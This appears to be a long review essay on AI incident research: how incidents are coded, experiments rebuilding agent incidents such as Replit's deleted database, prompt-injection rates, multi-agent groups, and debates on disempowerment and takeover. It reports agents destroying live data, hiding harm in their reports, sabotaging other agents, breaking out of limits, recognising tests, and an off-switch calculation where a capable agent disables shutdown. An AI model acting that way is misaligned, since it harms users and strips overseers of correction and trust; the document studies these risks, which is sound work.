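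The researchers checked the labels with a score on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Claude scored 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents. Against a smaller Claude model, it scored 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, 0.73 to 0.80 on the layer, and 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system. The deployer matters most for a contextual cause, but was among the hardest labels to code consistently.

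| Layer where the harm arose | Incidents | Share | Company never disclosed this type of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1,107 | 58% | 44% |
| Human interaction | 472 | 25% | 58% |
| Systemic | 315 | 17% | 60% |

The table omits seven incidents in which a company had disclosed the risk and then stopped. The coding rules assign a wrong output that harms the person it concerns to the capability layer, whatever led somebody to rely on it, so the table does not show that models caused 58% of the harm. In December 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Allmendinger and colleagues put this incident in the capability layer, but storing the cans away from the machines would presumably have prevented it too.

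The coders also recorded whether each harm came from the use the provider intended or from misuse. The paper gives no overall split, but it does give figures for types of risk. MIT's domain for malicious actors and misuse accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the smaller sample of 1,901, which makes misuse look rare. Misuse incidents were often left out of that sample because nobody had identified a company behind the system, so there were no filings to compare.

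In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either before the incident or in its next regular filing. Companies disclosed the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. This comparison favors companies because general warnings counted as disclosure. For example, Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk that its Bing chatbot would make things up.

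Companies that supplied the AI system had disclosed the risk to investors in advance in 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that only deployed it. Deployers may be relying on general warnings about defective products, as Allmendinger and colleagues suggest. The gap may also exist because the suppliers include large technology firms that write about AI at length.

### Whom people blame

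Journalists and coders have to judge who caused an incident, and they may share the intuitions of ordinary people. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested those intuitions in five online experiments in the UK and the US. In the basic story, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss.

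In the second experiment, the AI scored 80 and the user 51 when the AI had chosen to hack. When the user ordered the hacking, the AI scored 62 and the user 82. In the next experiment, an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts. Participants now blamed the person more, although the person was only following instructions, as the AI had been earlier.

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had skipped its security tests. Participants thought the developer had contributed about as much as the AI. They rated the user lower than before but barely changed their ratings of the AI.

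In the last experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. The user's score was 25, compared with 51 when other participants read about a single AI system, although the user did the same thing in both stories. An incident report that lists an agent's components may therefore lead readers to excuse the people involved.

None of the stories included a company that had given the agent too much access, so we don't know how participants would have judged Replit's shared database. An investigator with the logs might also judge differently from someone reading a short story about a crime.

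### How selection shapes the answer

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, all chosen because an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. The catalogue scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. This selection suits research on disobedient agents but leaves out agents that follow instructions and do damage because somebody gave them too much access. The loss of Grigorev's course platform probably wouldn't qualify, because his agent announced its "destroy" command and he let it run.

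Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents in a year. In 900 of them, an obedient agent had permissions it shouldn't have had, and in the other 100, the agent defied its user. A catalogue that used METR's rule would include at most those 100, and its contents would be the same if there were 9,000 permission incidents instead of 900.

The sources affect the list too. Of the 44 cases, 21 come from system cards, the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. That number may only reflect that Anthropic publishes more detail than other companies. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, which turned up more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. After a quick review, METR picked the ones it found most interesting. METR also warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they missed or didn't report.

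A collection of public reports of incidents involving children gives a different impression. Jiao and colleagues, who compiled it, attributed 59% of the incidents to human, organisational or deployment failures. Neither collection can show how common contextual causes are among all AI incidents.

Incident records also tend to leave out cases where precautions worked. If a read-only account stops an agent from deleting live records, no one is harmed, so under the OECD's definitions the attempt is a hazard and not an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues screened out hazards when they collected news reports from the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but companies have little reason to publicise them.

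### Two cases under three schemes

The risk score used patients' costs as a measure of their needs, and Replit's agent deleted live data during a freeze. The table's coding of each case is reasonable but not official.

| Scheme | Health-care risk score | Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; unintentional; after deployment | AI; intent unclear; after deployment |
| Ezell and colleagues | System: cost as the training target. Context: bills that understated some patients' needs. Cognitive: none | System: possibly the model's training. Context: access to live data. Cognitive: changing data during a freeze |
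| Allmendinger and colleagues | Unfair discrimination; capability layer; intended use | Lack of capability or robustness; capability layer; intended use |

The MIT scheme classifies the cause of both failures as "AI". This leaves out the hospital that used the risk score to select patients and the company that let a development agent write to live data. Someone using the scheme could just as accurately classify the risk score's cause as human, unintentional and before deployment, since people at Optum chose what the score would predict. That classification still leaves out the hospital.

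The OECD incident monitor's record *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) has the same weakness. Its AI-generated summary describes how the coding assistant ignored instructions, deleted the database and made up data, but omits that development work and the live site shared a database. Someone who read only this summary would conclude that Replit needed a more obedient model.

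A separate field for the deployer helps only if everyone defines the word the same way. The AI Incident Database lists Replit as both developer and deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU's definition, which includes business users, so their deployer would probably be SaaStr, the Replit customer that lost its data. A count of deployers' failures would therefore include Replit under the first definition and SaaStr under the second.

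Rules that allow only one cause lose information in a different way. The codebook that Allmendinger and colleagues used gives an agent deleting files as an example of a lack of capability or robustness. Another MIT subdomain covers systems that act against their users' intent, which also fits an agent that broke a freeze, but the coder can choose only one. Neither subdomain covers permissions. A single label was reasonable for comparing incidents with company filings, but it is of little help in deciding what to fix.

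Suppose that of 100 incidents, 30 happened only because of excessive access, 30 happened only because of a model's error, and 40 required both. If coders assign every joint case to the model, they will report 70 model failures and 30 access failures. A company reading those totals would expect better permissions to prevent 30 incidents, when they would prevent 70. If coders could record both causes, they would report 70 for each, which is how many incidents fixing that cause could prevent.

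## Rebuilding incidents to test their causes, 2026

Someone who codes an incident report can record the stated cause but can't check whether it produced the harm. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University tried to check this by experiment. Their system, ROGUE-AI, described in a November 2026 preprint, turns a report into an offline simulation and runs current models in it with and without the feature reported as the cause.

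### From a report to an experiment

Wang and colleagues treat each report as a causal claim. An agent with a certain task, in an environment that contains a hazard $H$, takes an action that causes a harm $h$. The hazard is whatever part of the environment the report blames. For a model $M$, its effect is

$$\tau_M=\Pr[h\mid do(H)]-\Pr[h\mid do(\neg H)]$$

where "do" means that the researchers put the hazard in or take it out themselves instead of observing where it happens to occur. This is the counterfactual test with the model held fixed and one part of the context changed.

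In the Replit rebuild, the agent works on a small application during a code freeze, and a user reports that the search for executives is broken. The tests and the live site share a database, as documented in a README file. The tests recreate the executives table on every run, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database.

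Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The average effect was therefore about 50 percentage points, but it varied a lot between models. GPT-5.6-luna kept the records in all six of its main sessions and in 60 repeats, so its estimated effect was zero.

The rebuild also relied on assumptions about the incident, because outsiders don't know whether Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data by running tests. The experiment shows that a shared database can lead to such a deletion, but the original deletion may have happened differently.

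Before testing any models, Wang and colleagues run a scripted reckless agent to confirm that it causes harm in the incident version of the simulation but not in the control. A model from a different company than the simulation's builder checks that ordinary work would lead to the hazard. The builders may not add any rule, pressure or hint that is not in the incident report. After each session, a program inspects the files or records to see whether harm occurred, because agents do not reliably report it. In 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136 harmful sessions, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

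### What happened in 108 rebuilds

The researchers collected 253 incidents and made 108 rebuilds of 96 of them. The table gives the share of sessions that ended in harm. The last column covers sessions with prompt injection, in which an attacker hid instructions in something the agent read.

| Model | Hazard present | Hazard removed | Hazard present, no attacker | Hazard present, prompt injection |
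|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 0% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 0% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 1% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 1% | 31% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 0% | 29% | 28% |

Real incidents also seldom involved prompt injection. Of the 72 incidents in the collection that had harmed someone outside a test or demonstration, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, 76 were prompt injections. A company that planned its defences around published demonstrations would therefore prepare mainly for a type of attack that caused few of the real incidents.

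Wang and colleagues label 17 of the 72 incidents as caused by an agent leaving its scope or breaking an explicit rule. They describe the 62 as cases in which an agent did its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard, which understates what some of the models did wrong.

The paper's headline figure is that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of its rebuilds. This includes every rebuild in which any model caused harm at least once, even if the researchers had to revise the rebuild first.

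| Outcome | Rebuilds |
|---|---|
| Supported: significantly more harm with the hazard | 32 |
| Suggestive: some harm, but the difference could be chance | 23 |
| Harm, but no control to compare it with | 2 |
| Harm only from older or weaker models | 23 |
| Harm only in later rounds, mostly after changes to the rebuild | 16 |
| No harm from any model | 12 |

In the main runs, 55 of the 108 rebuilds, or 51%, were supported or suggestive. The researchers then revised the 51 rebuilds in which none of the five models had caused harm, allowing more turns in some and adding product details missing from the reports in others. They made the same changes to the controls, so a change that simply made harm easier would have affected both versions. But because they revised only rebuilds that had produced no harm, the revisions could only raise the total.

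Some well-known incidents didn't recur. GPT-5.6-luna never emptied the inbox in the rebuild of Summer Yue's case, and neither GPT-5.6-sol nor Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the destruction of Alexey Grigorev's servers. In the Medicare rebuild, the five models entered a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, but they used a sign-in saved in the browser. In the original incident, OpenAI's model ran commands on the server through a security flaw, a much more aggressive act. The rebuild shows that models will use access they happen to have, but it provides little evidence about whether they would hack a portal.

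### Warnings, rules and approvals

To learn why the agents caused harm, Wang and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the rebuilds that each model had failed most often. Some changes applied only to certain rebuilds, so small differences between the rows below mean little.

| Change | Sessions with harm, range across models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Irrelevant note after each tool output | 83–98% |
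| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| User repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned | 67–100% |
| Task names the safe method | 17–60% |

Repeating a rule against changing data probably did little because an agent that doesn't realise the tests will delete live records has no reason to think the rule applies. In the Replit rebuild, the effective note said the tests drop the production database. Anyone who knows enough to write that note could separate the databases instead, which would be safer. Such warnings are more useful when the repair will take months, or when a tool can detect the danger by itself.

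A warning also can't help a model that understands the danger and acts anyway. The researchers reran 208 harmful sessions from the point of the mistake, making one small edit each time. In 22 of its 49 sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept causing harm no matter which edit they made, even when they added a warning immediately before the action. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 15 of 49, and GPT-5.6-luna in none of 34. Two models with similar harm rates may therefore need different fixes.

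Requiring a user's approval prevented the harm in all 135 sessions where the researchers tried it. With approvals, GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 40% without any protection. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with approvals than without, though the tasks in the two groups differed. The "user" was a program that approved only what the task required, and a real user may be less careful, as Grigorev was.

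Approvals also have to cover a tool's description, not just its name. In one rebuild, an attacker altered a tool after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, which software checked at every use. The fingerprint check is a form of change control, much like the check that would have caught Grok's old instructions.

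The researchers also rebuilt the start of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues had found that agents in that attack gathered on an improvised message board. The researchers gave 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 separate tasks and told half of them that their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. One line in a configuration file listed a message board. All 35 agents without a key read the board, and 11 posted requests on it, the first after about a minute. When the line listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

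In a larger run with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted on the board, though this run also included a sentence about scoring that may have encouraged them. No agent got its key, because the agents holding the keys never opened the board. The experiment reproduced the requests for help but not the cooperation or the attack.

### Why 2% doesn't mean that models hardly matter

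Wang and colleagues calculate that differences between rebuilds explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explain 2%. They conclude that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on its environment and task. This fits their main runs, in which all five models caused harm in 18 rebuilds and none did in 51. But the 2% figure doesn't mean that a better model would prevent only 2% of the harm.

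Suppose an old model and a newer one attempt the same four tasks. Neither causes harm in two of them. In the other two, the old model causes harm every time and the newer one half the time. Switching to the newer model would halve the harm, but the model explains only 9% of the variance in harm rates and the task explains 82%.

The share also depends on what the researchers varied. Their rebuilds covered 38 combinations of setting and cause, but the five models belonged to roughly the same generation.

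*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired four coding-agent frameworks, the software that runs a model and gives it tools, with five models and gave each pair 500 harmless tasks. Agents overstepped in 19.5% of the 10,000 runs, for example by copying live passwords into a file. The framework explained 56% of the variation in this rate between pairs, the model 21%, and the combination of the two 23%.

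The context still mattered most, but the model's share was ten times as large as in ROGUE-AI. The ranking of frameworks may not carry over to other tests either. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing, had the lowest rates of overstepping, between 0.2% and 4.5%. In *SNARE*, OpenHands running the model GLM-5 had the highest rate of all 20 framework-model pairs, at 57%. *SNARE* deliberately steered each pair towards the scenarios most likely to make it overstep, and neither figure estimates everyday risk.

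Results from older and newer models suggest that the model itself plays a larger role. Four older or weaker models repeated 23 incidents that the five main models had avoided. Wang and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 rebuilds. The five main models ranged from 15% to 35% on the same rebuilds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly did better than the worst of them, but the gap between 12% and 15% could be due to chance. Anthropic's safety filter had blocked 30 other rebuilds, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also built many of the simulations, so it was not an ideal model to test.

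*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) shows more clearly how a model and its context can both be decisive. Two copies of a model each had a job to finish on a shared system. The system permitted each copy to sabotage the other's job, although neither was supposed to. Kanchi first tested three models with and without sabotage on their list of suggested actions. When the list left it out, no copy sabotaged the other in 624 episodes, even though the tool was still available. When the list included it and the copies were competing and knew what they would gain, the three models committed sabotage in 18, 48 and 52 of 52 episodes.

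Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never committed sabotage in 100 episodes, under conditions where earlier models had done so in 9 of 10. Either repair would have worked for the earlier models. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its environments were designed to make sabotage advantageous.

Finished products may behave differently from models in a researcher's software. Wang and colleagues ran the Replit rebuild in two coding products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both asked for permission because of the freeze and left the records alone in all three sessions. In the researchers' own software, the model used in Claude Code had deleted the records in one of three sessions. Three sessions are too few to show that the product made the difference. In every session of another rebuild, both products copied empty placeholders for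 files stored in the cloud and then deleted the originals.

### When agents work in groups

Other agents are part of an agent's context too. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to a single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 and to a group of copies with different roles. Ten of the tasks were to give business advice in situations like those that had led to US enforcement actions, such as discriminatory lending. The other two were to write software that would be more profitable if it did harm. In one of these, treating a hospital patient cost eight times as much as discharging them, so a program that minimized costs would send people with sepsis home.

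On average, the groups did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. For the business advice, the ethics score measured how well the advice followed Anthropic's published principles. Single agents refused more of the requests for this advice, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap. Human raters who didn't know who had written the advice gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and groups 0.38.

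The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers divided the work into narrow pieces, and an agent responsible only for financial projections rarely considered who might get hurt. Colleagues didn't reply to agents that raised concerns and left them out of later emails. Adding a reviewer didn't reliably help, because reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work.

Since the model was the same in both arrangements, the grouping caused the difference. But with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business advice and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, while staying at 0.14 on the remaining task, recommending news articles. Groups of GPT models showed no consistent gap, and single GPT-4.1 agents scored poorly as well. The results support testing groups separately, but they don't show that groups generally behave worse.

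### What a test of the model can't settle

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Oxford give a general argument for testing the whole system. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

$$B=f(M,S,C)$$

where $M$ is the trained model, $S$ is the software around it, including its prompt, memory and tools, and $C$ is the setting, including the users and whoever oversees them. Imagine two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. A test of the model gives both clinics the same score, so it can't tell anyone which clinic is safer.

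Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether an answer helps the user check it. They also tried four sets of instructions on three models. Instructions to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2, the maximum, but left GPT-4o at 0.33. A developer therefore can't assume a prompt that works with one model will work with another.

The argument rules out proof from model tests alone, but such tests can still be good evidence. GPT-4o scored about the same under all four sets of instructions, so its score under any one would have predicted the others. Tests of a deployed system have a similar weakness, because the company may later change the prompt. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest running models in a fixed set of standard configurations, which would at least make results comparable.

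They also consider the objection that companies already monitor their products in use. They reply that figures such as clicks and retention measure the company's success, not whether users are well served. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o is an example.

### Short simulations and missing records

Rebuilding incidents tests the whole system, but in simplified form. ROGUE-AI's sessions last at most 10 to 26 turns, depending on the simulation, whereas Lemkin worked with Replit's agent for days. Short sessions may miss faults that develop slowly, such as an agent losing an early instruction.

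Models also did most of the research. They found the reports, labelled the causes, built the simulations and reviewed one another's work. The researchers checked some of this work by having GPT-5.6-sol rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the originals. Overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the old, but the two versions agreed on whether the incident recurred in only 6 of the 11 cases. Chance could explain some of the disagreement, since each version had only about three sessions, but the result for any single rebuild is still much less reliable than the overall pattern.

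Better simulations would need more detailed incident reports. METR says that the public material behind its list of agent incidents is often very limited, which makes the incidents harder to interpret. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examined 22 incidents and found that nine of the reports didn't say whether the agent could have completed its task by permitted means. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a rebuild should make this possible. Wang and colleagues add that reports seldom include the model's version, the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the last thing the agent read before it did the damage. The companies involved could often find all four in their logs.

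## Whether the lessons apply to more advanced AI

OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o in about a day, xAI deleted Grok's old instructions, and Replit separated its databases. None of those systems tried to prevent the repairs. Researchers disagree about whether such fixes would still work on much more capable AI.

This disagreement reflects two research traditions, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls downstream and upstream safety. Downstream work assesses a system where people use it, such as a self-driving car on certain roads at certain speeds. Upstream work examines what a model can do regardless of setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The fixes above were mostly downstream, but fears about advanced AI mostly concern upstream safety.

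### Safety as a matter of context

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the main defences against harmful outputs belong downstream of the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail. Their reason was that whether an output does harm often depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email looks like any other email, because the malicious part is the web page it links to. To avoid writing any phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. A more capable model would have the same difficulty, since it still couldn't see the page.

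Narayanan and Kapoor say that their essay is mainly about misuse and applies "less strongly" to accidents and reward hacking. They also accept that models should refuse some requests in any context, such as those for sexual images of children. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule favoring either is unhelpful. That seems right. The GPT-4o update and the Replit deletion weren't misuse, so the phishing argument barely applies to them.

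Their later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), adds a premise that does cover accidents, which is that organisations won't let a system make important decisions until it has handled less important ones reliably. A robot that steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be sent back for more development long before it was given any real authority. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, with some help from regulators, to keep people in control. They note that Waymo, which was careful, prospered, while Uber had to sell its self-driving car unit.

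Some of the agent incidents count against this premise. Summer Yue tested OpenClaw on a small inbox for weeks, and it still failed on her real one. Replit's agent could change live data when the project was only days old. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that market forces didn't work well for social media feeds. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, but researchers still argue about what feeds do to their users. The argument is therefore much stronger for AI harms that people can easily trace to the system than for harms that are as hard to establish as those of feeds.

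*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes a broader objection. It disputes, among other things, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without also aligning them. Speed matters because organisations need time to learn from small failures, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that regulators could be too late to act if adoption is very rapid. In ROGUE-AI, environments explained far more of the variation in harm than models did, but the five main models were of roughly the same generation, so this finding can't settle whether the lessons apply to more advanced AI.

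### Losing influence with no system at fault

Feeds ranked by engagement are a small example of a future that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts by observing that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue but helps less with goals that are hard to measure.

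Christiano expects that for a while, people will notice when a proxy fails and replace it. But as the systems become more complicated, people will have to automate the repairs too, and will judge those repairs by another measurable goal. In the end, millions of systems pursuing simple goals will in effect oppose any large correction. He doubts that everyone will ever agree that something has gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer.

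Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over economies and governments even if developers learn to align each AI system with its designers' intentions. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well, they say, partly because they need people. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A state would have much less reason to listen to its citizens if it relied on taxes from AI profits instead of their labour. Competition then pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, since those that insist on strict human oversight lose business to those that don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot use, adds an earlier stage in which people lose out to other people who work with AI.

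Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post, thought that such a halfway state wouldn't last. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms like those from Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, he thought they would lose nearly all control. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asked how shareholders would lose their money, since AI-run companies would still have human owners. On this view, a few people might become enormously powerful without humanity as a whole losing power.

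Facebook's history supports parts of both views. Its staff found a way to reduce false content without advanced AI, but Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't extend it to all posts if doing so would materially reduce engagement. A perfectly obedient AI system would presumably have followed Zuckerberg's decision. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore right that aligning a system with its owner doesn't remove a bad incentive.

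Cases like this give less support to their claim that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence and permanently lacking any realistic way to regain it. Facebook could have changed its formula at any time. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might not always be able to make such changes. Once AI systems do most of the work in the world, he said, almost everyone "doing anything" will be an AI system that doesn't want people to reverse the change. His explanation assumes that the systems would resist, a premise the economic argument didn't need.

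### Neither solvable nor sufficient

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a November preprint from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, Großmann (2026) makes three claims that argue more generally against relying on the model alone.

- Alignment has no fixed target. People's values conflict and change, and AI systems may help to change them.
- Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet it everywhere. Checking simple properties of a neural network is already computationally hard in the worst case, monitors miss things, and training relies on proxies.
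- Even a system that met its target could contribute to harm through its interactions with other systems and institutions. For example, if police software sends more officers to one district, they record more crime there, and the software then sends still more officers.

He also warns against calling a system misaligned just because harm followed. Intentions are vague enough that people can afterwards describe almost any bad outcome as unintended, so investigators should judge a system against a target set in advance.

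Supporters of an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI dispute Großmann's second claim. They propose combining a model of the world, a precise safety requirement and a program that checks whether the AI system meets it. Großmann replies that such a guarantee is only as good as the model of the world, which is likely to be wrong somewhere in an open and changing environment. This is a fair reply for a system that can do almost anything, but his standard is too demanding for narrower harms. For example, a read-only database account gives a firm very strong protection against deletions by its reporting agent, without requiring the firm to settle what human values are.

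His third claim also has critics. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter doubted that slow disasters of this kind were plausible if developers could align each system with its designers at little extra cost. Another gave the optimistic argument that people don't want bad things to happen, so they would ask their AI systems what was coming and what to do about it, including how to cooperate with one another. The same commenter then gave the pessimistic reply that an AI system that follows people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. For example, it won't tell someone their plan is foolish if they prefer not to hear it.

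The evidence for the third claim is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Großmann cites studies including Shen and colleagues' experiment on groups of agents, but acknowledges that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. He concludes only that companies and governments shouldn't wait for alignment research before preparing for harm, not that the research is useless.

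### When a system resists correction

Other researchers think people can learn little about the greatest danger from the failures of 2012 to 2026. People noticed those failures and mostly reversed them, and the fixes worked because the systems had no aim that conflicted with being fixed. A more capable system with such an aim might treat a rollback or a new prompt as an obstacle.

The claim about noticing needs qualification. Hospitals used the biased risk score for years before outsiders found the problem, and deaths can't be reversed. Christiano also expects problems to become harder to see. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely dangers arise in a world where very few people understand the most important fields. But the claim about aims holds for most of the cases. GPT-4o, for example, flattered its users but did nothing to stop OpenAI from replacing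 it.

The second half of Christiano's 2019 essay explains how a conflicting aim could arise. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that sought influence for itself would also score well, because good scores lead developers to trust it with more. If developers then promote the systems that seem honest, they reward the appearance of honesty. Großmann describes a related idea from Ngo and colleagues, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as intended in training while keeping a different objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) restates the concern so that it applies whatever the system's goal, by treating people's power to override a system as a disadvantage to that system.

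A simple calculation shows why greater capability could matter. Suppose an agent cares only about finishing its plan, and people will stop it with probability $q$. If it leaves the off switch alone, it finishes with probability $1-q$. If it tries to disable the switch, it succeeds with probability $p$ and finishes, or it fails and people certainly stop it. It does better by trying whenever

$$p > 1-q$$

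If $q$ is 20%, the agent needs a better than 80% chance of success. A weak agent with a 30% chance will leave the switch alone, while a stronger agent with the same aim and a 95% chance will disable it. An easy fix in a weak system is therefore poor evidence that a strong one will be easy to fix.

But the calculation assumes that the agent cares about nothing except its plan. If it also cares enough about accepting correction, it will leave the switch alone however capable it becomes. Much of the dispute is about how likely training is to produce each kind of agent. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay treats deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and keep defences outside the model in case these checks miss it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* considers a takeover plausible but rejects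 Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that it is more than 98% likely. Christiano wrote in 2019 that his median expectation was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

The July 2026 incidents don't show which of these views is right, because the agents broke into outside systems without permission but were mostly trying to pass or cheat on their tests.

### Aims that a model learns from its users

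A third position lies between these two. If a company trains its model on data from its use, a bad incentive in the product can become a learned behavior of the model, and perhaps eventually a goal. Changing the deployment context later may not remove the fault, even though it began there.

Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated ratings, and it learned to single out gullible users. Großmann describes a further step, which he calls performative target shift, in which a system changes the preferences that people later use to judge it. For example, a companion app might learn to make users dependent because dependent users give higher ratings. Its developers could then take the rising ratings as a sign that the product was improving.

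Such habits can also spread beyond the setting where a model learned them, as Anthropic found with the model it deliberately trained on tasks that allowed cheating. But none of this shows a model resisting correction to protect an aim it learned from users. A researcher could test for that by training one copy of a model on real user ratings and a matched copy on the same ratings in shuffled order. The researcher would then tell both copies that they were due for retraining, give them a way to interfere, and compare how often each did. Until someone finds a difference, the middle position is a reasonable warning, but its last step has no direct evidence. It still gives companies a practical reason to fix bad incentives before they collect training data from the product.

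### What three fixes take for granted

Changing the proxy from cost to illness worked for the health-care risk score, but this fix requires people who can recognise a better proxy and have the authority to adopt it. The risk score only made predictions, so a more capable version would have predicted illness better. For a system that acts to raise its own score, greater capability makes the fix less reliable. Großmann cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that optimising a model harder for a proxy first improved its real performance and then reduced it. A new proxy that is good enough for today's system may therefore fail for its successor. If a system has a hidden aim, a new proxy would not change that aim, only the one the system has to pretend to have.

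Limiting access is the most robust of the three because it doesn't depend on the system's aims. But the limits have to hold, and OpenAI's agents got past theirs by exploiting flaws in the company's infrastructure. People also have to keep the limits in place when competitors are removing theirs, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that many won't.

A system may not need to bypass its restrictions if people act on its advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) treats users' reliance on a system as something that can grow, so a system restricted to giving advice may gain influence over time. Suppose an agent can read a firm's accounts but can't make payments, so it recommends payments to a manager. In the first month, the manager rejects one in five. After a year of good advice, she approves all of them without looking. The agent's permissions haven't changed, but it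 can now in effect spend the firm's money. More capable systems give better advice, so this weakness is likely to grow with capability. The firm could slow the growth of the agent's influence by having someone check a random sample of the payments from scratch.

The third fix is to give the system accurate information about its setting, such as a note that the tests will erase live records. This assumes the system would behave well if it knew the facts. If so, greater capability helps, because a better model can work out more of the facts itself. But if the system would misbehave anyway, the information may have no effect or may even help it do so. In replays, Mythos 5 often continued its attack after acknowledging that the target might be real.

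Giving a model more information can also make its test results harder to interpret. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often on such tests, which suggests that a model can look safer because it recognises a test. He also cites evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being watched. Developers therefore have a reason to be honest about which machines an agent may access, and to use the same wording in tests and in real use so that the instructions don't reveal whether the agent is being tested.
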